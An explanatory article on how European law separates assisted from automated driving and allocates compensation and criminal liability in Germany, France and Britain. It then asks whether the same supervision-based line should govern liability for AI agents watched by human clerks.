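# Who answers when a supervised system fails: Europe's line between assisted and automated driving, and AI agents

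## How Europe separates assisted from automated driving

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches while the driver watches the road. Suppose one is turning at a junction in a town when its software misses a cyclist. The driver notices half a second too late, and the car knocks the cyclist down. Somebody will have to pay for the injury, and a prosecutor may ask whether anybody committed an offence. The driver was watching but not steering. The owner may have been at home. The manufacturer supplied the software that failed, but sold it with a warning that the driver must stay alert.

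In Europe, responsibility depends first on the kind of system that was running. If the system only assists, the driver has to keep watching and stays responsible for control of the car, whereas a driver may look away if the system drives by itself. National lawmakers and courts use this distinction, to differing degrees, when they decide who pays and who goes to court. The distinction is also a current political issue. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, reports in its *Q&A* (2026) that EU member states may vote, possibly on 15 December, on whether to approve a Tesla system that requires the driver to keep watching. The system was once called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

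The same question has come up for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions in other software or in the world. People supervise some agents much as a driver supervises a car that steers itself, by watching them with the ability to stop them. Views differ on whether the person watching should answer for the agent's errors. One view is that the European line should stay as it is and apply to agents too. Another is that the line should move, so that the maker answers once the human only watches. A third is that the line should be dropped and whoever put the system to use should answer. Judging these views requires knowing what the line is, and people often misdescribe it.

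### The levels and the legal categories

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an overview of the EU rules by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, and the driver supervises it continuously. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, but only within its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for), and the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its operating conditions, even when something breaks. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

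The line between assisted and automated driving falls between Levels 2 and 3. It has little to do with how much steering the car does, and a good Level 2 car can look identical to a Level 3 car from the next lane. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, calls this by far the most significant division on the scale, because the human in an assisted car must attend to the road, while the human in an automated car may attend to something else until the car prompts them to take over. The Simmons & Simmons overview defines Level 3 correctly but later blurs the distinction by describing it as automation "where human supervision is still required". Level 3 requires the human to be available, which is much less demanding than supervising.

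The SAE levels are an engineering standard, and EU law has its own categories. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) defines an "automated vehicle" as one that can move autonomously for certain periods "without continuous driver supervision", though a driver may still have to intervene. A "fully automated vehicle" moves "without any driver supervision". These categories correspond roughly to Levels 3 and 4. A fully automated vehicle need not be able to drive everywhere, so a shuttle that can only drive around one business park may qualify. The car in the cyclist example fits neither definition. Under the regulation it is a car with a driver, however capable its equipment.

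Many of the more detailed, lower-level rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes technical regulations that the EU and other parties apply. These regulations govern type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs before selling a vehicle model. An authority grants it after checking the model against the rules.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, is the central text for automated vehicles. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Once active, the system must "perform the driving task instead of the driver" and manage every situation, including its own failures. Where the regulation gives no specific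 test, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

When the system meets something it cannot deal with, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and keeps driving until the driver takes over or the car has stopped. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a manoeuvre to bring itself safely to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request started, unless there is a severe failure. The driver can't climb into the back or go to sleep, because the car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, and must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

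Fully automated vehicles come under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Its original text covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in a car park. The vehicle may have an "on-board operator", who can ask it to stop, or confirm a proposed manoeuvre while it is standing still, but who "shall not drive". Cars that also have an ordinary driving mode may switch between modes only at a standstill, so nobody has to take over at speed. Approval of whole vehicles of this kind was at first limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to lifting that limit, but only for automated parking.

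In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems, the first global ones, and expected them to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But the United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the treaty's parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

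UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted cars. It calls the technology Driver Control Assistance Systems, or DCAS, and defines these as systems that help a driver with steering and speed together on a sustained basis. It treats them as SAE Level 2.

| Rules | What they cover | SAE level | The human's job while the system is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver control assistance (DCAS) | 2 | Watch the road and the system all the time, and correct errors |
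| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | 3 | Stay in the seat, available, and respond to a takeover request |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Roughly 4 | No driving or supervision; an operator, if there is one, may ask for a stop |

### Why the driver of an assisted car stays responsible

DCAS and automated driving systems both steer and control speed for long periods. But according to UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171, only an automated driving system can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected within its operating conditions without further help from the driver. DCAS handles common scenarios and may fail to recognise others, so the driver has to notice what it misses and correct it. The introduction concludes that, "as a consequence", switching DCAS on brings "no transfer in the driver's responsibility", and the driver still answers for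 controlling the car.

Whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre, "the responsibility remains with the driver." Regulation 171 treats the two cases differently in one respect. If the system starts the manoeuvre, its makers must have designed it to follow national traffic rules, whereas if the driver starts it, the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal.

According to the next paragraph of the introduction, a system may be unable to comply fully with traffic rules, because the rules are complicated and differ from country to country, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". In law, "deemed" means treated as true for the purposes of a rule. The sentence gives the driver the job of catching the software's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that drivers do catch them. The same introduction warns that drivers may supervise less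 as systems get better.

Carsten objects to precisely this arrangement. His example is a BMW lane-change system that the EU approved through an exemption procedure for new technology, before Regulation 171 existed. The car can change lanes without the driver pressing or confirming anything, because the approval counts a glance at the side mirror as confirmation. In his view the driver of such a car has "pretty much lost authority" over the manoeuvre and yet remains responsible for its safety. He calls it a fundamental ethical problem that when the system errs, the human answers for it on the ground that the human should have noticed. (Regulators have since gone further in this direction: ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes an extension of DCAS that permits overtaking without explicit confirmation.)

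The drafters have a decent defence. A system that cannot handle everything is dangerous if nobody supervises it, and a rule that reduced the driver's responsibility whenever the software took the initiative would encourage drivers to relax at exactly those moments. "You are responsible throughout" is a clear instruction for drivers and probably the right one. This defence does not address whether it is also the right basis for deciding who should bear the cost after the instruction has failed.

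### What the line leaves open

It is a mistake, or at least a large overstatement, to treat the line between assisted and automated driving as a rule about liability, as people often do. Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a community post on a European Commission discussion site and not a Commission position, summarizes the line as "Liability = driver (L2) vs OEM (L3)", where OEM means the car manufacturer. The mistake is understandable, because the formula is handy and Regulation 171 repeatedly uses the word "responsibility".

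Who pays for a crash doesn't determine which category a system belongs to. If a manufacturer promised to cover every crash that happened while its DCAS was running, the system would still be DCAS, because it still couldn't handle everything by itself and a driver would still have to watch. Automated lane keeping would likewise keep its classification if a national parliament made car owners pay for every crash involving it. Type approval sorts systems by what they can do and whether somebody has to watch them. The driver's responsibility for control follows "as a consequence", and it is not the same as a duty to compensate a cyclist the car hits.

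Compensation and punishment fall mostly to national law. Regulation 2019/2144 sets requirements for type approval but has no article on compensation. In the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission leaves member states free to regulate how those vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. UNECE adopted the driver-facing measures in Regulation 157 "without prejudice to driver behaviour rules" in each country, and it did not intend Regulation 171 to set requirements for drivers. According to Simmons & Simmons, national law still largely assumes a human at the wheel. Sweden's regime for testing automated vehicles, which their survey covers, is a counterexample to the Futurium formula, because the person who activates the system counts as the driver and remains responsible while the system drives.

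The common statement is still right that the category shapes what a court can expect of the driver. A driver who reads a newspaper while DCAS is running has neglected the supervision on which the system's approval depends. Under automated lane keeping, the same driver may have done nothing wrong, provided national traffic law permits reading and no takeover request has sounded. This difference will often matter a great deal to the outcome, but how much depends on which of several kinds of liability applies.

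Under fault liability, a person pays for harm they caused by failing to take due care. The injured cyclist would have to show that the driver was careless. This is easy if the driver was on the phone, but hard if the driver was watching properly and reacted as fast as anyone could. In the hard case, the cyclist may get no compensation under fault liability, even though the cyclist did nothing wrong either.

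Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The law attaches the duty to pay to a role or an activity, such as running a motor vehicle. The reasoning is that whoever introduces a risk and benefits from it should bear its costs. For cars, the liable person is often the keeper, who runs the vehicle for their own account and is usually its owner, whether or not they were driving. The category of the driving system therefore matters far less to a cyclist seeking compensation for medical bills under a strict rule.

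Under product liability law, manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products. The EU's 2024 directive counts software as a product. The cyclist would have to prove that the system was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The system's failure to detect the cyclist would not by itself prove a defect. The manufacturer would probably reply that nobody claimed DCAS would detect everything, which is why the car had a driver. Regulation 171 has no rule on who pays, but its reasoning can indirectly help a manufacturer in court.

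All three may apply to one crash, and different people may end up owing money for it. Compensation makes good a loss, and an insurer can usually pay it. Criminal punishment is the state's response to an offence. It normally requires proof that the accused was personally to blame, and a prison sentence cannot be passed on to an insurer. A driver can be acquitted of injuring the cyclist while the insurer pays the cyclist in full. Anyone who says that the driver "answers" for a DCAS crash therefore needs to specify whether they mean compensation or criminal punishment.

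### The same line for AI agents

An AI agent can work under different amounts of human attention. For example, an agent might pay a company's suppliers. As an assisted agent, it prepares each payment but sends no money until a clerk approves. As a monitored agent, it makes the payments by itself while the clerk watches on a screen and can stop it. As a delegated agent, it works through the night with nobody watching, and the clerk checks the results in the morning or not at all. The software may be identical in all three modes, and switching between them may take a single change of settings. With a car, by contrast, an authority has approved the system for a particular kind of use before anyone buys it.

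An assisted agent most closely resembles a lane-change system that waits for the driver's confirmation. A delegated agent resembles a fully automated vehicle, at least in that nobody is supposed to supervise it. Automated lane keeping has no exact equivalent here. Its counterpart would be an agent that a person could safely ignore until it asked for help, and that kept the situation under control while it waited for an answer.

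The monitored agent corresponds to DCAS, and closely. The system starts actions by itself. When all goes well the human contributes nothing visible. The human can intervene at any time, and the arrangement relies on the human doing so when the system gets something wrong. The clerk at the screen and the driver at the junction are both passive monitors: their only part in the task is to watch a system and step in if it fails. (In law the driver is more than that, being "in charge" of the car throughout. In practice, for much of the journey, this is what the driver does.)

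The comparison between cars and agents depends on the case where a clerk monitors the agent's payments and is expected to step in when something goes wrong. If the clerk approved a payment, one can ask whether the clerk had enough time or information to make that decision properly. If nobody was watching, the dispute is between the provider, which developed the agent or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the person or organisation that put it to use. In the monitored case, under the logic of Regulation 171, the clerk is responsible for a payment the clerk didn't choose, because the agent couldn't be trusted with every payment and the clerk was there to catch its mistakes. Many people will find that uncomfortable. If it is fair to hold the driver responsible after only half a second to react, there is a case for holding the clerk responsible too. If the driver never had a real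 chance to prevent the crash, applying the same rule to agents would be just as unfair to clerks, who hold no licence for the job and may see a payment only after the money has gone.

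## Who pays and who is punished after a crash

In Germany, an injured pedestrian can claim compensation without knowing whether a human or a computer was driving the car. The claim goes to the insurer of the car's keeper, who is liable either way. The kind of driving system matters more later, when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer and when a prosecutor decides whether to charge anybody. In France and Great Britain, motor insurance also pays victims, but unlike Germany, both countries have passed special criminal rules for automated driving.

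### The keeper's insurer pays first

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay for the harm if its operation kills or injures somebody or damages property. The victim doesn't have to prove that the keeper did anything wrong. The main exception is force majeure, roughly an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented, and a software error will not normally qualify. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, counts technical defects and errors of the automated system among the ordinary dangers of running a car, which are the keeper's risk.

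The keeper may not be able to pay, so EU law obliges member states to make motorists carry liability insurance and gives injured people a claim directly against the insurer. In Germany, section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act provides this claim. According to the research service, victims can get paid quickly this way, without a long trial about fault or technology. The insurer can still dispute how bad the injury is or argue that the victim was partly to blame.

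The category of driving system affects how much the keeper can owe. Section 12 caps the keeper's strict liability per accident at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. The caps rise to €10 million and €2 million if the damage came from the use of an automated driving function. The lower caps apply to a DCAS crash. Few claims by a single pedestrian will come near either limit, and the caps don't apply to anyone liable for carelessness under the general civil code.

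The driver is liable too, but only if at fault. Section 18 presumes fault and puts the burden of disproving it on the driver. If a victim sues a DCAS driver under this section, the driver has to prove that they were taking proper care, even if the victim can't show that the driver was looking at a phone.

A driver who loses on this point but was merely slow to react will usually pay nothing to the victim, because a German motor policy covers whoever drives the car as well as the keeper. The keeper's premium may go up, however. Leaving aside deliberate harm, the insurer can reclaim money from the driver only in special cases, such as drunk driving, and only within limits.

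Under section 8, keeper liability does not cover anyone who was operating the vehicle when it injured them, which ordinarily means the driver. The research service's conclusion that keeper liability protects accident victims without gaps is therefore nearly right for pedestrians and passengers, but not for drivers. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a barrier, the driver has no claim against the keeper under section 7 and has to seek compensation from the manufacturer or private accident insurance. The same probably applies to someone who was lawfully reading when a Level 3 system crashed, because section 1a treats the person who switches on an automated function as the driver even while the system steers.

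When two cars collide, however, section 17 lets a keeper avoid sharing the other keeper's loss by showing that the accident was unavoidable, meaning that both keeper and driver took every care the situation called for. This defence isn't available if a defect in the car or a failure of its equipment caused the accident. So the keeper may still have to bear part of the loss when the software fails, even if the driver supervised perfectly.

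### What a German driver may stop doing

An earlier paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describes Level 3 driving as impermissible, or at least problematic, before legal changes in 2016 and 2017. The technology let drivers attend to other things, which the law did not yet allow. Sections 1a and 1b, which permit Level 3 driving, took effect on 21 June 2017.

Section 1a requires the system to be able to control the car, comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and let the driver override it at any time. It must also recognise when the driver needs to take over, give enough notice, and warn the driver about improper use. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions. The section used to refer to "highly or fully automated" driving, which did not match the SAE levels well. The Deutscher Bundestag, in its *Fünftes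 Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), replaced this with "automated", and the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, consented on 8 May 2026. In substance, the section covers Level 3.

Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while such a system is driving, but must stay alert enough to take over. The driver must do so *unverzüglich*, which in German law means without culpable delay, if the system issues a takeover request or if the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

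The duty to notice obvious circumstances is a little awkward, because a driver whom the law allows to read can hardly be at fault for missing a faded lane marking. A sensible interpretation is that the circumstances must be obvious to somebody who isn't watching the road, such as a violent jolt or snow covering the windscreen. "Without culpable delay" doesn't specify a number of seconds. The ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157 is a rule about the car and doesn't entitle a German driver to ten seconds.

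According to a German Bundestag document on the 2017 rules, driver-assistance systems don't meet the technical conditions that allow a driver to look away, so looking away while using one can still count as negligence.

To help settle who was driving, section 63a requires cars with an automated function to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system issues a takeover request, or a technical fault occurs. After a crash, the keeper must arrange for anyone who needs these data to pursue or defend a claim to receive them. The normal storage period is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident that caused injury or damage. The entries can show that a takeover request began six seconds before impact, but not whether the driver was asleep or why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

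Section 63a's record-keeping requirement covers only cars with an automated function as defined in section 1a, so it does not apply to cars that have only DCAS. This is strange, because a driver's liability and possible punishment when using DCAS depend largely on whether the driver was paying attention. Since the Act requires no such record for these cars, lawyers have to rely on witnesses and whatever else the car stored.

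### Vehicles without a driver

In 2021 the Bundestag added rules for vehicles that drive themselves in an approved operating area. Under section 1d, such a vehicle needs no driver, but a natural person, the "technical supervisor", must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. Section 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive without permanent monitoring, and most of the supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

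If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it is across a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor instead orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must refuse and stop. DCAS relies on the human to catch the machine's errors, but this vehicle must also catch some of its supervisor's errors.

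The supervisor's liability is milder than a driver's because, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the presumption of fault in section 18 doesn't apply. A victim who sues the supervisor must therefore prove carelessness under the civil code. The keeper remains strictly liable under section 7. Keepers of vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, such as slow shuttles, are normally exempt from strict liability, but the Act removes that exemption if the vehicle was driving autonomously.

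The keeper must also maintain the driving system, make sure somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, and store thirteen kinds of data, including speed, weather, software version and external commands. Third parties with a claim can ask for these data. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that the 2021 law relies mainly on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person wanting a vehicle for their own use could hardly meet its demands. In practice, the keeper of a driverless vehicle will be a business.

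These rules have been little used so far. In April 2026 Germany's vehicle authority told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit corresponding to Level 4. Trials take place under separate permits, for which section 1i requires a reliable person on site to monitor the vehicle constantly.

### Who can be punished

When a crash injures or kills somebody, German prosecutors use the ordinary offences of negligent bodily injury and negligent homicide. They must prove that a particular person failed to take due care and that this caused the harm, and they can't rely on the presumption in section 18. Section 1b matters indirectly, because if the law allowed the driver to look away, looking away was not in itself careless.

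German prosecutors can't charge the manufacturer as a company. As Gless and Ligeti (2023) point out in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Germany is among the countries that still reject corporate criminal liability, because its criminal law rests on individual guilt. The authorities can impose a regulatory fine on a company, but this is not a criminal penalty. Prosecutors can charge individual engineers and managers, but they would have to connect an injury on the road to something that one of them carelessly did or failed to do, perhaps years earlier.

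The EU has harmonised technical standards for automated driving and worked on civil liability, but it has left out criminal liability. Gless and Ligeti see this as a gap and argue that the EU should add rules to fill it. If nobody was careless, it is hard to call the absence of punishment a gap, since criminal law isn't supposed to punish blameless people. Their argument is stronger when many people in a company each made a small mistake and together put a dangerous system on the road. Under German law, there may then be nobody to convict, even though the company as a whole behaved badly.

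French law allows companies to be prosecuted, including manufacturers of automated cars. Ordinance 2021-443 of April 2021 amended the French Highway Code, with effect from September 2022. Article L123-1 relieves the driver of criminal responsibility for an offence that results from the car's manoeuvres while an automated driving system controls it within the system's conditions of use. Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for involuntary killing or injury during those periods if the prosecutor proves that the manufacturer was at fault.

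This transfers responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer only in part. The driver is protected automatically, but the manufacturer's guilt has to be proved, so nobody is guilty if the system makes an error that no competent manufacturer could have foreseen. The driver also has to stay ready to respond to a takeover request, and becomes responsible again on taking control or when the transition period after a request ends without a response. Compensation works as before. Under a 1985 law, the insurer of a vehicle involved in an accident has to compensate an injured pedestrian almost regardless of who was at fault.

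British law started from a worse position for victims because Great Britain has no general keeper liability. A pedestrian ordinarily has to show that a driver was careless, which is impossible if the car was driving itself and the person inside was entitled to ignore the road. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer pays first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Germany didn't need such a statute because section 7 already made the keeper liable. The British provisions have been in force since 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, so DCAS crashes stay under ordinary negligence law.

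The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on criminal liability. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as careless driving, but not from duties like keeping the car insured. The immunity ends if the system asks the user to take over and the user hasn't done so when the transition period expires. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to a regulator for how the car drives, and it commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds required information. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the immunity needs further regulations before it takes effect. In 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full scheme.

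### When the manufacturer has to pay

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to the law firm CMS in *Expanded product liability from the end of 2026* (2025). The new rules apply to products that reach the market from that date. A car sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, unless somebody has substantially modified it in the meantime. A large software update may count as a substantial modification.

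The new directive lists software as a product, settling a question that lawyers had argued about for decades under the 1985 rules. *Product liability extended*, a summary by the German chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK), includes AI systems among the products the directive covers. The victim can sue the car manufacturer or the maker of a defective component, which may be the company that wrote the driving software.

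A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, what uses were reasonably foreseeable, whether the product can go on learning after sale, and which safety rules applied. A DCAS manufacturer that expects drivers to lose concentration can't assume that its warnings to stay alert will defeat a claim. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory reasons that guide courts in reading it, warnings can't by themselves make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use can include a user's lapse of concentration.

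The directive also changes when the manufacturer's responsibility ends. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale. This made sense for a ladder, but a car may receive new driving software every month. The new directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer may therefore have to pay for harm caused by a defect that an update introduced, or by its failure to supply an update the car needed to stay safe.

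The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard for somebody with a broken leg and no access to the car's software, so the directive offers several kinds of help:

- Once the claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
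- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, it may be enough for the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. The presumptions make a claim against the manufacturer easier to start and harder to stall, but most pedestrians will still find it simpler to claim from the keeper's insurer.

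The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover financial loss on its own. It doesn't cap the total, as DIHK notes, so in a catastrophic crash the manufacturer could owe more than a keeper whose strict liability stops at €10 million.

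Germany's bill to carry out the directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), had its first reading on 4 March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives its scheduled start as 9 December, and PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) confirms that the bill, like the directive, covers products from that date onwards. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard experts on 13 April (Ausschuss für Recht und Verbraucherschutz, *Wortprotokoll der 31*, 2026). In its comments on the *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK criticised the disclosure sections in particular and asked for procedural fairness. The national statute matters because a directive binds states, not companies. If a state is late, a victim there can't sue a manufacturer on the directive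 alone, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### The same collision under three systems

A man's van has broken down on a German motorway, and he is standing beside it, partly in the lane. A car hits him and breaks his hip. The keeper of the car is at home. (The example has to take place on a motorway or something like it, because the Level 3 rules don't allow the system on roads open to pedestrians.)

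In one version, the car is running DCAS and the driver notices the man too late. In another, a Level 3 system starts a takeover request when the lane markings disappear, and the driver is still putting away a laptop at the moment of impact six seconds later. In the last, the car is driverless and has a technical supervisor in a control room some distance away.

| System | Who pays the victim first | Who else may owe compensation | Whom a German prosecutor could charge |
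|---|---|---|---|
| DCAS | The keeper's insurer | The driver, unless the driver disproves fault; the manufacturer, if the system was defective | The driver, if inattentive; in theory a careless employee of the manufacturer |
| Level 3, takeover request pending | The keeper's insurer | The driver, unless the delay was excusable; the manufacturer, if the system was defective | The driver, if culpably slow; in theory a careless employee of the manufacturer |
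| Driverless | The keeper's insurer | The manufacturer, if the system was defective; the supervisor, if careless | The supervisor, or somebody responsible for maintenance or design, if personally careless; possibly nobody |

Under all three systems, the man with the broken hip gets his compensation from the same source, and his carelessness in standing in the lane may reduce the amount. He has little reason to sue anyone else unless his losses exceed the cap.

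For the insurer, the differences are larger. After paying the victim, it can try to recover some or all of the money from the manufacturer. In the DCAS case, the driver's duty to supervise can limit how much it recovers. Under the directive, a third party's failure doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the manufacturer of a defective system owes the victim no less because the driver should have intervened. But when the insurer and the manufacturer divide the bill between them, each side's share under German law depends on how much it contributed. The driver's inattention counts against the insurer because the insurer stands in for the driver.

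With Level 3, the insurer has a better argument. The driver was entitled to look away until the request came, and the system had to keep driving safely while the request was pending. The manufacturer had also made a binding declaration that the system could do what section 1a requires. The stored data will show when the request began, and if it came late, that also helps the insurer. In the driverless case, no driver's inattention could reduce the manufacturer's share, though poor maintenance or a supervisor's mistake might. The insurer still has to show that the system was defective. If a careful human driver would also have hit the man, there may be no defect, and the cost then stays with the keeper's insurer.

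Such recourse has often failed so far, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages attribute to the difficulty of proving software errors and limited access to system data. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions should help, because the directive also allows claims by anyone who has taken over the victim's rights, as an insurer can under national law. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste also report that costs are expected to shift from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers. That seems likely for driverless cars, but for DCAS it will depend on how much weight courts give to the driver's failure to watch.

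Criminal exposure changes the most. A DCAS driver who was looking at a phone risks a conviction for negligent injury. A driver who was watching and reacted as fast as anybody could should be acquitted, but may first face an investigation in which their own word is the main evidence that they were paying attention. The outcome for the Level 3 driver with the laptop is less certain, because a German court would have to decide whether the six-second delay was culpable. In France the same driver would be safe from prosecution for the car's manoeuvre if the transition period was still running, and in Great Britain the 2024 Act will give similar protection once the immunity is in force. The driverless car's technical supervisor may not have known that the man was there. Unless the supervisor ignored a signal or approved a dangerous manoeuvre, a German prosecutor would have to look for someone careless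 among those who built or maintained the car.

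## First view: liability follows control, and whoever must supervise answers

The first view applies Europe's line between assisted and automated driving to AI agents unchanged. A clerk who has agreed to watch a payment agent and can stop it answers for its mistakes, as a DCAS driver does. This responsibility ends only when the provider declares that nobody has to watch the agent. With most agents, answering for a mistake means paying compensation, because a mistaken payment is rarely a crime.

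The idea of tying liability to control predates current AI agents. Soh (2020) explored it for cars in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators wrote their rules assuming that humans control the regulated activity, and that an AI system acting without human intervention can break the link between control and responsibility. Proponents of the first view try to preserve that link by insisting on a human supervisor until the provider openly takes over.

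### The case for holding the supervisor responsible

Suppose a fraudster emails a company, posing as a supplier with a new bank account, and the company's AI agent sends €40,000 to that account. The clerk supervising the agent had the changed account number on screen for two minutes before the money left. A court can decide whether the clerk was careless by asking what the screen showed, what the employer had told the clerk to check, and what a careful clerk would have noticed. Judges have long experience with people whose job is to watch, such as lifeguards. It is much harder to judge whether the provider built the agent carelessly, which takes expert witnesses and access to the provider's records.

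Fault liability also normally requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. A supervisor can't easily claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, since the company only needs a supervisor because the agent makes mistakes. Nor can everyone involved just blame the software. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Stanford white paper which argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Under the first view, responsibility at least falls on someone whose job was to stop the agent.

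This is less harsh for employees than it sounds, because employers normally have to compensate outsiders for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. Freelancers and private users who supervise agents on their own account have the most to lose.

They could buy insurance, which is easier when it's clear who is liable. An insurer can't sensibly price a policy for a freelance bookkeeper's payment agent without knowing whether the bookkeeper or the provider will have to pay. The provider has the same difficulty deciding what to build and what to charge. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, expect unresolved liability to affect the price and adoption of automated vehicles.

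The rule's best feature is probably that responsibility shifts through a declaration made in advance. A provider could make a binding declaration, like the one German law requires from manufacturers of Level 3 cars, that its agent can pay known suppliers up to €5,000 unsupervised. The clerk would then know before starting the agent whether to watch it, and the provider couldn't advertise an agent that needs no supervision without accepting liability. If responsibility depended instead on how much control the clerk actually had, the clerk might find out only in court whether they had to watch it.

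British law also identifies the responsible company in advance, as the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity". *Embodied AI* (2025) urges policymakers to define a similar role for other AI systems that act in the physical world.

### Five levels for AI agents

The proposal that develops the comparison with cars most fully began as *Levels of Autonomy*, a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In it, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed an "autonomy scale" for agents and used Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to illustrate how the scale could work. Three of them expanded the paper into a policy brief, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, which the think tank Interface published in April 2025 in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

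The brief starts from the difficulties of suing over an agent's mistake. The harm may be purely financial, or spread so widely that it's hard to identify. One company may have trained the model, another written the software that connects it to outside tools, and a third sold the product. Because agents are unpredictable, it's hard to prove that more care would have prevented the harm. And when an agent misreads a vague instruction, it may be unclear whether the user should have written a better one or the developer should have built an agent that copes with vagueness.

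Interface borrows from British vehicle law the principle that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to control the system. It also borrows the practice of insurers paying the victim first and recovering the money later, companies' duty to share data, and the idea that responsibility can return to a human who has had enough warning.

It then sorts agents by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can reach outside systems. Liability changes along the scale:

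- At Levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable.
- At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers and integrators who make the agent's more advanced decisions possible.
- At Level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability.

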